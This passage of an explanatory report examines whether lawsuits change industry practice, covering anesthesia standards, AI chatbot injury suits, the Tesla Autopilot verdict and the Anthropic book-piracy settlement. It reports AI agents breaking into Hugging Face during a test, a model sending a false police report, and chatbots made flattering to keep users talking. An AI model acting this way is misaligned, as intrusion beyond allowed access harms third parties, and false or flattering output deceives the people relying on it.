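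The society also began collecting insurers' files on malpractice claims that had ended. These "closed claims" described rare accidents that a single hospital might see once in a decade. Breathing problems accounted for about a third of the claims in the early results, and most of the patients involved had died or suffered brain damage. This suggested a need for devices that raise an alarm when a patient isn't getting enough oxygen. In January 1990 the society's guidelines began requiring one of them, the pulse oximeter, which clips onto a finger and measures oxygen in the blood.

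Closed claims can show how accidents happen but not how often, because the files leave out operations that went well and injuries that led to no claim. To find the accident rate, John Eichhorn, who had led the work on the Harvard standards, counted serious accidents among about a million relatively healthy patients at the nine hospitals between 1976 and mid-1988. He found eleven caused solely by anesthesia, five of them fatal. Only one of the eleven happened after the standards took effect, and that patient survived.

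These numbers are encouraging but small. The hospitals had ten accidents in the first nine and a half years. At that rate they would have had about three in the next three years, but they had one, a drop that could easily happen by chance. Oximeters were also becoming cheaper and better in the 1980s, just as radio sets had before the tugboat ruling, so some hospitals would have bought them anyway. Still, many insurers cut anesthesiologists' premiums around 1990, and they had a financial reason to judge the improvement correctly.

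Anesthesiologists were responding to the accumulated cost of claims rather than to a single ruling, and their insurer helped develop a checklist to reduce that cost. Malpractice premiums usually did not depend on a doctor's own record, so a doctor had little financial reason to act alone, but a standard for the whole group could lower everyone's premium.

Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else pays for their mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out when the benefit is likely to outweigh this harm. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, make them pay part of each loss, inspect them, require safety measures or refuse to cover them. But insurers that compete for customers may set prices too low and demand too little, and some have encouraged customers to treat safety as box-ticking or to hide information. Trout, who works for a company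 that underwrites AI risks, expects insurers to improve safety less where customers already punish unsafe products.

The Harvard insurer was in a good position by these standards. It covered nine departments that did similar work, the accidents had a few recognizable causes, and the precautions were easy to check.

### Six conditions, thirteen cases

The cases so far suggest six conditions that might help a ruling or settlement change what an industry does:

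- **Clear rule:** people can tell what they have to do.
- **Workable alternative:** they can buy or build something that complies, at a price that keeps them in business.
- **Gatekeeper:** someone such as a record label or an insurer can refuse to let a product or service go ahead.
- **No contracting out:** a disclaimer cannot remove the duty.
- **Rivals pay too:** competitors cannot save much money by ignoring the decision.
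- **Not reversed:** no legislature or higher court undoes the result.

The table applies these conditions to thirteen cases. Many entries are matters of judgment. A dash means the condition does not apply.

| Case | Clear rule | Workable alternative | Gatekeeper | No contracting out | Rivals pay too | Not reversed | What happened to practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MacPherson*, car wheels (1916) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Carmakers documented more tests, but testing had already begun |
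| *T.J. Hooper*, tug radios (1932) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unknown; most tugs probably had radios |
| *Larsen*, steering shaft (1968) | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Columns changed before the ruling |
| *Helling*, eye tests (1974) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Testing rose, perhaps slightly because of the ruling |
| *Tarasoff*, threats (1976) | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Therapists warned more often |
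| *Grimshaw*, Pinto (1981) | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Ford recalled the car before the appeal |
| *Grand Upright*, sampling (1991) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dense sampling declined faster |
| *ProCD*, software licenses (1996) | Yes | – | No | – | – | Yes | Companies kept their disclaimers |
| Smith & Wesson agreement (2000) | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Major rivals refused to join |
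| Target settlement (2008) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Little sign of change elsewhere |
| *Cablevision*, remote recorder (2008) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Partly | Investment rose, and others copied the design |
| *Osorio*, table saw (2011) | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | Most manufacturers did not add the brake |
| Meta judgment (2026) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not yet | So far | Too early to tell |

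A clear rule helps a ruling change industry practice, but it is not enough. *MacPherson* was clearer than *Larsen* about what carmakers had to do. *Osorio* was as clear as any ruling in the table, yet most saw manufacturers still left out the brake.

A company with no workable alternative can only pay or leave the market. SawStop's patents kept Ryobi's competitors from freely copying the saw brake. The chemical companies that supplied plastic for implants had no way to make the implants safer, so they stopped selling to implant makers.

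Gatekeepers matter most when an industry has many small producers. A court could hardly monitor every rapper with a sampler, but it did not have to, because a few record labels decided what reached the shops. Venture capitalists had a similar role after *Cablevision*. Other changes happened without a gatekeeper. Therapists needed no one's approval to make a phone call, and carmakers tested their own wheels.

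The ability to limit liability by contract explains much of the difference between software and cars. Buick's duty did not depend on a contract, but Timberline's license limited its liability to the price of the program. Employers used handbook disclaimers in much the same way.

The condition about rivals fits the failures best. Smith & Wesson, Target and the table saw makers would all have faced costs that their competitors could avoid, and the industry did not follow in any of these cases. Meta's lawyers seem to have recognized the problem, since part of what Meta pays depends on whether its rivals accept similar terms.

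Defendants can act quickly when competition is less of an obstacle, as two cases described by Schwartz show. In 1983 a jury awarded $2.1 million to the widow of a man who had died in a head-on crash on the Pacific Coast Highway. Within days, California's transportation department announced a 1,200-foot barrier between the lanes. The department had no competitors, and local property owners had for years been asking it to separate the traffic. In 1993, after a large verdict over a road accident, Domino's dropped its promise to deliver pizza within 30 minutes. Its president said the verdict was "certainly the thing that put us over the edge." Domino's had competitors, but dropping the promise required no new technology.

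Legislatures reversed few of these results. Congress protected gun makers in 2005, after the Smith & Wesson agreement had already failed to spread. Washington's legislature passed a law in 1975 that many saw as an attempt to undo *Helling*, but the state's highest court held four years later that the rule had survived. California's legislature wrote a clearer version of the *Tarasoff* duty into law.

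### Cases that fit badly

*Helling* met five of the six conditions but may have had only a small effect, probably because the test was already spreading, as radios were before the tugboat ruling. The six conditions may therefore be more useful for predicting when practice will change than for showing that a ruling changed it.

*Tarasoff* fits badly for the opposite reason. The court's final rule was vague, which should have weakened it, but therapists followed a simpler rule that was no longer the law. A profession's own summary of a ruling can give practitioners a clear rule, as an insurer's checklist can.

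*ProCD* and *Cablevision* hardly fit the list, because they allowed companies to do something instead of requiring it. Companies don't have to be forced to use a permission that makes them money, but the ruling must be clear and someone must want what it allows. *ProCD* changed little because software companies were already using their licenses. Storing customers' recordings had looked legally risky before *Cablevision*, so investors had more reason to respond to that ruling.

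The list also leaves out the type of remedy. The judge in *Grand Upright* ordered the infringing conduct to stop, so a label could not simply pay and continue. The jury in *Osorio* awarded only damages, which a large manufacturer could pay and keep selling the same saw. But *MacPherson* and *Tarasoff* were also suits for damages, and they changed practice, so a ruling does not always need an order to stop to have that effect.

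Thirteen cases are far too few to settle which conditions matter. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, so at least 51 combinations do not appear in the table. Some conditions also tend to occur together. A gatekeeper that enforces a rule on everyone also ensures that rivals pay, so *Grand Upright* does not show which of these two conditions mattered.

### Why famous cases mislead

The cases in the table are there because somebody thought they mattered. Americans file tens of thousands of product liability suits a year, and Polinsky and Shavell note that the media pay particular attention to suits over widely sold products that hurt many people. Law teachers and historians then choose from the cases that people remember, so they are less likely to write about a ruling that an industry ignored.

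Suppose courts condemn 1,000 industry practices, and 200 of them change within a few years. In 20 cases the ruling caused the change, and in the other 180 the practice was already in decline or a regulator stepped in. If writers choose famous cases only from the 200, every famous ruling will seem to have worked, even though only 10 percent of those 200 rulings, and 2 percent of all 1,000, caused the change.

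The surveys of doctors and therapists have a milder version of this problem. *Helling* and *Tarasoff* attracted researchers because they were dramatic and specific, so the results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary malpractice ruling. Selection can also hide successes, because a redesign that follows a confidential settlement produces no famous case.

Comparisons help more than additional famous examples would. Wiley compared Washington with 16 other states, and without them the rise in eye tests would have looked like a clear result of the court's ruling. A fairer study would also choose its cases before anyone knew how they affected practice. It could take every appeals decision from a single year that condemned an industry's custom, and check the industry's practice ten years later.

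## What have injury lawsuits changed in AI products so far?

Companies have already changed their products, although most of the injury lawsuits over AI are less than two years old and few have reached a verdict. Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, OpenAI gave parents some control over how teenagers use ChatGPT, and Tesla stopped including Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, as a standard feature on new cars in the United States and Canada. It is too early to check AI companies' practice ten years after a ruling.

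The lawsuits probably sped up the chatbot changes, but the companies made them before any court required it, and regulators, legislators and journalists were also pressing for similar changes. Regulators influenced Tesla's changes more than the jury's verdict did.

| Case | Subject | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A boy's suicide after using a chatbot | Mostly survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025; settled in January 2026 |
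| *Raine v. OpenAI* and similar California cases | Suicides, delusions and other harms after using ChatGPT | Before trial |
| Florida State University shooting suits | ChatGPT's alleged help to a gunman | OpenAI has asked for dismissal |
| Suits by Florida and eight other states | Safety claims and children's data | Filed between June and October 2026 |
| California's suit against OpenAI | A break-in by AI agents | Filed November 16, 2026 |
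| Munich ruling on Google | AI-written search summaries | Decided against Google in June 2026 |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | A fatal crash with Autopilot on | Jury verdict in August 2025; trial judge upheld it in February 2026 |

### A limited ruling on Character.AI

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI, an app for talking with chatbots that imitate fictional characters and celebrities. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months, spent more time alone and quit his basketball team. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024. That October, Garcia sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google, which had supplied the developer with computing services and later licensed its technology.

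The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, so she had to assume that Garcia's account was true. They argued that the app was a service, and that strict product liability covers only products. In her *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), Conway noted that courts generally do not treat words or ideas as products. She therefore separated Garcia's objections to what the chatbots wrote from her objections to how the company built the app. Garcia's design objections were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had chatbots that imitated human habits such as stuttering.

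Conway held that Character.AI was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app," and not from "ideas or expressions within the app." She relied partly on a Florida case in which a man hit by a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft claimed its app had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the alleged cause was its design, not the information in it.

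Commentators have read the ruling differently. The legal news service Mealey's (2025) reported that a chatbot is a product under Florida law and that its output is not protected speech. The law firm Winston & Strawn read the ruling more narrowly, saying the app counts as a product only if the defect lies in its design. Two defense lawyers, McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), also tie the result to the alleged design defects. The narrower reading is closer to Conway's wording. On speech, too, she wrote only that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, so the defendants could still argue the point later.

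Conway also let the negligence claim continue. She accepted the argument that by releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. Garcia had also argued that the company's control over the app gave it a duty to prevent Sewell's death, much as a hospital has a duty to a patient in its custody, but Conway found no authority for that comparison.

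A defendant usually can't appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Character.AI and Google reached confidential settlements with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. The law professor Eric Goldman predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the ruling would encourage more lawsuits, but warned that early wins like it might give plaintiffs false hope.

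### The cases against OpenAI

More lawsuits followed. On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had died by suicide that spring. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from the people close to him, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), which called the suit the first of its kind against the company.

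By January 2026, families and users had brought similar cases in several California courts. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3, began the process of assigning twelve of them, including the Raines', to a single judge. OpenAI supported this, but the Raines, whose case was the oldest of the twelve, opposed it. The order paused most proceedings until the new judge took over.

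That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft was also a defendant by then. The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

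Other cases are proceeding separately. A federal judge in San Francisco refused to pause a lawsuit over a murder-suicide while a related state case continued, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. In Florida, OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University.

In April 2026 a woman claimed that ChatGPT had fueled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he would use it to threaten her. A California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The order applied only to his account, which OpenAI had already suspended.

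### State attorneys general join in

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they share lawyers and that the complaints contain long identical passages. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims.

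The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making safety promises, especially to parents, that it did not keep. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent and made its models flattering and humanlike to keep people using them. Bernard and Hendrix note that the case resembles the states' case against Meta, which had settled seven weeks earlier. A state that sues over deceptive claims generally does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular person's death, which is the hardest thing for families to prove in their cases.

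The state complaints also cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. The evaluation organization METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Iowa added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of such agents.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. Four days earlier, advocacy organizations had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes several other incidents, including a false report that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police. The organizations want a court order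 rather than damages.

OpenAI will have trouble using its usual defenses here. It cannot easily blame a customer for misuse, because the agents were running in its own test. Most people also would not consider breaking into a computer system a form of speech.

### A verdict against Tesla

The only jury verdict among these cases concerns Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and control a car's speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and looked for it while pressing the accelerator. The car went through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

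Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 percent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.6 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

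The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to check that they were watching the road, and exaggerated what the system could do. They did not have to explain every decision its software had made.

### How the companies defend themselves

OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a "software based service," according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that American courts have typically treated software as a service. If Schulman agrees with OpenAI, the families would lose their strict liability claims but could still try to prove negligence. Conway's decision does not bind Schulman, who sits in another state's courts. The distinction between a product and a service matters less in Europe, where new rules define software as a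 product.

Free speech is the defense that could apply most broadly. Character.AI argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what its chatbots wrote. Conway let the company assert that right on their behalf, as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller assert the rights of its young male customers. But she found that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT.) She cited a 2024 case in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice if a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

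The free-speech group FIRE considers this analysis cursory. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* points out that the First Amendment has for decades defeated similar lawsuits against other media, including those by parents who blamed video games for a child's violence. The comparison is imperfect because a game's writers chose its dialogue, whereas nobody at Character.AI chose or read the sentences that Sewell received. But the company did choose how to train the model, and a court might consider that expressive enough to be protected.

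The suit over the Florida State University shooting could produce the next ruling on the issue. The widow of a man killed there has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Section 230 looks like a weaker defense, because a chatbot composes its own answers instead of displaying other people's posts. A company could reply that the answers derive from other people's writing and the user's own prompts. According to the National Law Review article, the defense is highly unlikely to succeed, partly because plaintiffs are targeting design features. The *Garcia* settlement left the defense largely untested for chatbots.

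In June 2026, a court in Munich ruled that Google is legally responsible for its AI Overviews, the summaries its search engine generates and displays above ordinary results. A company whose search engine only lists links can argue that other people wrote the pages, but this is harder to argue when its own software writes the text. The ruling has no force in the United States, and the case did not involve a death or an injury.

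Proving causation may be the families' biggest obstacle at trial, because a person who dies by suicide makes that decision themselves and may have had many other troubles. In the Raines' case, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it about reaching out to people around him (MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025)). Conway accepted Garcia's allegations that the danger was foreseeable, but no jury has decided whether a chatbot caused a suicide.

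In the FSU shooting case, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). *Tarasoff* raised a similar issue, but the victim there was identifiable, and a therapist knows each patient, while ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025.

OpenAI also told the court that Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to his death. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which quotes the filing, OpenAI pointed to terms of use that prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on its output as their only source of truth.

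Such terms are much less useful against an injury claim than against a company's claim for lost money, like Mortenson's. Misuse also counts for less if the company could foresee it. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that people turned to ChatGPT for deeply personal decisions and that, with so many users, it sometimes encountered people in serious distress. A jury might treat a misuse defense as the jury in *Benavides* did. It found McGee, who admitted taking his eyes off the road, mostly responsible, but Tesla still had to pay for its share.

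A company can win on these defenses and still pay heavily. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes defendants facing broad discovery into design decisions and internal testing, then pressure to settle because verdicts are unpredictable. Character.AI never got a final ruling on its free-speech argument.

### Finding a safer design for a trained model

Showing a safer alternative design is easier when plaintiffs can criticize a specific part, such as Task X in Toyota's throttle program. A language model has no equivalent part, so there is no line of code that makes ChatGPT agree with a user who has delusions. Developers write the program that trains the model, but the model's behavior depends on billions of numbers that training adjusts.

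The plaintiff could propose training the model differently, but the alternative has to be safer overall. A model trained to end every conversation about suicide might cut off people whom a conversation would have helped. A model can also answer the same question in different ways, which makes it hard to prove that a different version would have changed one person's conversation.

Statistics might help a plaintiff show that a safer model would have avoided the dangerous answer. Suppose an expert runs 1,000 test conversations similar to the one at issue, and the model gives a dangerous answer in 40 of them. A retrained version does so in only 10, all among the original 40, so it would have prevented 75 percent of the dangerous answers. If the real conversation was typical, the plaintiff can argue that the retrained version would more likely than not have avoided the dangerous answer. If it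 still failed in 25 of the 40, it would have prevented only 37.5 percent, and the plaintiff could not use this argument even though the retrained version was safer.

OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent. In 2026 it reported further gains from giving the model short summaries of earlier safety concerns. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then its default model, safe responses improved by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent in cases of harm to others.

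These figures come from the company's own tests, but they show that engineers can make a model's behavior safer without tracing that behavior to a line of code. Federal courts do not let plaintiffs use a later improvement like this to prove that the earlier product was defective, but California's highest court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases in 1974. The families in San Francisco therefore have another reason to want ChatGPT classified as a product. They would still have to show that OpenAI could have made the improvement before the harm occurred.

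Plaintiffs can avoid much of the problem by challenging features built around the model. The request to coordinate the San Francisco cases lists ChatGPT's persistent memory of personal details, humanlike mannerisms, flattery, encouragement to keep talking and constant availability. Some of these are easy to change. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains how parents can turn off memory and set hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT, so a version without those features existed by then. The plaintiffs' lawyers in *Benavides* had a similar advantage, because General Motors already sold a driver-assistance system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check whether the driver was looking ahead.

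But a feature that is easy to change may not have caused the harm. A chatbot without memory, for example, can still give a dangerous answer in a single conversation. Flattery is more central to the families' complaints, but it comes largely from training, so it is still difficult to prove that a better alternative existed.

California law makes the task easier for plaintiffs, who can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines make this argument, among others. Alternatively, a plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The consumer test does not apply when a product is too complex for ordinary users to have reasonable expectations about its safety, and OpenAI could argue that language models are too complex in this way.

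### What the companies changed, and when

Each company changed its product while facing lawsuits, but never under legal pressure alone:

| Product change | Lawsuits at the time | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023: Tesla recalls about 2 million cars to add driver alerts | *Benavides* and others pending | Federal safety investigation since 2021 |
| December 2024: Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers | *Garcia*, filed in October; a Texas suit that month | Press coverage |
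| September 29, 2025: OpenAI launches parental controls | *Raine*, filed on August 26 | Two state attorneys general, a Senate hearing and a federal inquiry |
| November 25, 2025: Character.AI completes its ban on open-ended chat for minors | *Garcia* ruling in May; more suits in September | Regulators' questions and a new California law |
| January 2026: OpenAI introduces age prediction | About a dozen California cases | Plans to allow adult content |
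| January 2026: Tesla stops including Autopilot as standard | *Benavides* verdict in August 2025 | A California case over Tesla's marketing |
| May 7, 2026: OpenAI lets adults name a contact to alert | Coordinated California cases | Earlier alerts for parents |

The recall came 20 months before the Miami verdict. Tesla did not accept the federal regulator's analysis but agreed to send its cars a software update with more prominent alerts and further checks on drivers. Tesla later decided to drop Autopilot after California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled in December 2025 that the company's use of the name was misleading. The department threatened to suspend Tesla's license to sell cars in the state, the company's largest American market, unless it corrected the problem. Tesla was also moving its more advanced system to monthly subscriptions, which a free alternative would have made less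 attractive. The verdict may have contributed to the decision, but these other reasons are enough to explain it.

Character.AI announced its ban on October 29, 2025. Until the ban took full effect, minors could chat for up to two hours a day, and the company promised better age checks. Garcia had complained about the lack of age checks, and Conway had listed it among the alleged defects. But in its announcement, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators, not the lawsuits. Federal regulators had begun an inquiry into chatbots in September, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots in October. A defendant also has good reason not to credit a lawsuit for a safety improvement, because the other side could quote the remark in court.

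OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued. The company wrote that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to do so sooner. A week later, it promised parental controls within a month in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), and said that its work on responses to distress was already under way.

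The controls arrived 34 days after the lawsuit. They included alerts to parents if a teenager showed signs of acute distress, which closely matched the Raines' concerns. The short delay suggests that the lawsuit affected the timing of the controls more than the idea behind them.

OpenAI also said that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had helped inform its approach. They had unusual influence because they were reviewing the company's plan to change its corporate structure. On September 16, the day Garcia (2025) testified before a Senate committee, OpenAI announced in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it would estimate which users were under 18.

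OpenAI began rolling out its age prediction system in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses signals such as the age of an account and the times of day when its owner is active, and it applies the teenage settings when the prediction is uncertain. Misclassified adults can send a selfie to an identity-checking company. The lawsuits gave OpenAI a reason to build the system, but so did its preparations to allow adult content, which requires some way to identify children (Reuters, *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts*, 2026).

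OpenAI kept adding safeguards as the cases accumulated. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that can notify a friend or relative when an adult user may be in danger. In July 2026 OpenAI began telling parents when it banned a linked teenager's account for violent activity. The company presents such changes as independent of the litigation. It used the word "Separately" to introduce news of the coordination of the California cases in a post that also covered its mental health work.

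Meta was not a defendant in *Garcia* or *Raine*, but in October 2025 it announced that parents would be able to switch off teenagers' private chats with its AI characters. Meta was facing the same federal inquiry and its own bad publicity. The comparison is rough, but since a company with different lawsuits made a similar change at about the same time, some of the cause was probably common to the whole industry.

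Lawsuits may also have contributed to the other pressures on AI companies. Seven states introduced chatbot bills in 2025, and Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* attributes them partly to the cases against Character.AI. The organization supports the plaintiffs, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Garcia did campaign for the California law. If her lawsuit helped to pass it, any changes companies made because of the law are partly a result of the litigation.

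None of this shows that the changes have reduced harm. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, died by suicide in April 2026, three months after OpenAI began introducing age prediction worldwide. His father alleges in a lawsuit that Mathias had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says the complaint describes ChatGPT's safeguards as insufficient. One death cannot show how often the safeguards fail, but discovery in the California cases could force OpenAI to hand over its records on this.

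## Have copyright cases changed how AI models are trained?

Unlike the families suing OpenAI over what a chatbot told their children, copyright owners object to developers copying millions of books, songs or pictures to train a model. The copyright lawsuits are the closest current parallel to the sampling cases. One difference is that a listener can hear a sampled horn, but a reader can rarely tell which books a chatbot learned from, so owners often need discovery to find out what a developer copied.

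Copyright lawsuits have changed some of the data used to train AI models. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is paying $1.5 billion over pirated books, and the music generator Suno has replaced all its earlier models. But Anthropic had begun buying books before any author sued it, and Suno has disclosed little about how it trained the replacements.

### How Anthropic got its books

*Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) states that Anthropic could have bought books from the start but preferred to avoid what its chief executive called "legal/practice/business slog." In early 2021, one of its founders downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. The company then took at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis and two million from another, Pirate Library Mirror.

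Anthropic later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons," though it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to find another source. Turvey asked major publishers about licenses but let the conversations lapse. His team instead bought millions of print books, many of them secondhand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

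Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued in August 2024, too late for their case to have caused this change. The general threat of lawsuits may have caused it, because authors had been suing OpenAI and Meta over training data since 2023.

### What the judge allowed

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled on *Bartz v. Anthropic* and considered each kind of copying separately. To train a model, Anthropic's engineers copied selected books into a working set, removed clutter such as page numbers, and converted the text into sequences of numbers, which they copied repeatedly during training. Alsup held that this was fair use. He compared it to a person reading widely and then writing something new. Such a person, he reasoned, may have to pay for a book but not each time they remember it.

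The authors did not claim that Claude had given anyone a copy of their work. Anthropic had placed filters between the model and its users. Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if the output had been infringing.

He also accepted the scanning, but for the narrower reason that each digital file replaced one print book and stayed inside the company, so the number of copies did not increase. A developer that scanned a book and kept the paper version would have a weaker argument. As in the Cablevision case, the court described the process it approved in enough detail for other engineers to copy it.

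Alsup did not excuse the pirated library. Anthropic argued that it needed those copies for training, but it had kept even the ones it decided not to train on. He found no exception in the Copyright Act for AI companies.

### A price for piracy

Although Anthropic had won on training, it still faced a trial over the pirated library. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant willfully infringes. For about 482,000 books, that comes to $72 billion, the theoretical maximum given in Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Even at the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, the total would have been about $360 million.

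Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), it must also destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate sites, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment. It must keep them longer if another case legally requires it to. It can keep its scans of purchased books.

The agreement does not require Anthropic to withdraw or retrain any model. In it, the company stated that no part of the LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror collections was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. Many news reports nevertheless describe the settlement as payment for training Claude on pirated books. Alsup found that Anthropic had trained various models on parts of these collections, but this does not contradict the company's statement, because a developer can train models that it never sells.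 Neither the statement nor the requirement to destroy files mentions Books3.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. By then authors and publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books used to train* (2026). *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first payments, of $2,203.56 per book, went out in the week of November 23. They covered about 70 percent of each award because Anthropic had not yet paid the last $450 million. That sum was due in September 2027, but Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made it payable within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

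### What other developers can learn from Bartz

The case gives developers a strong financial reason to buy books rather than pirate them. If a company can buy and scan a used book for $20, half a million books would cost it $10 million, compared with $1.5 billion at the settlement's price for pirated ones. Authors gain very little from this change, because they earn nothing from sales of used books.

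The settlement does not license any future training. Frankfurt Kurnit's *What you need to know about the Anthropic AI copyright settlement* calls it "somewhat narrow" and notes that Anthropic can still train on books it acquires legally. Publishers' and authors' groups emphasize the warning to other companies. In *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), published by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser, the head of the Association of American Publishers said the deal shows AI companies that they cannot build models on pirated material. Other developers disclose too little about their data to show whether they have acted on that warning.

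The case also gives developers a reason to keep better records. Fair use is a defense, so the company has to prove the facts that support it. Anthropic had given the plaintiffs a spreadsheet showing the mix of data behind various models, then took it back, and Alsup held the resulting gaps in the evidence against Anthropic. A developer that wants to rely on his ruling should be able to show where it got each book. But the plaintiffs also used Anthropic's internal messages against it, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to keep thorough purchase records but be less candid in emails.

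Legislation also encourages developers to document their training data. European Union rules that began to apply in August 2025 require developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires a similar disclosure. If documentation improves, it will be hard to tell how much of the improvement *Bartz* caused.

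### Music generators replace their models

Suno and its competitor Udio turn a written request into a finished song. The three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued both in June 2024 for training on their recordings without permission.

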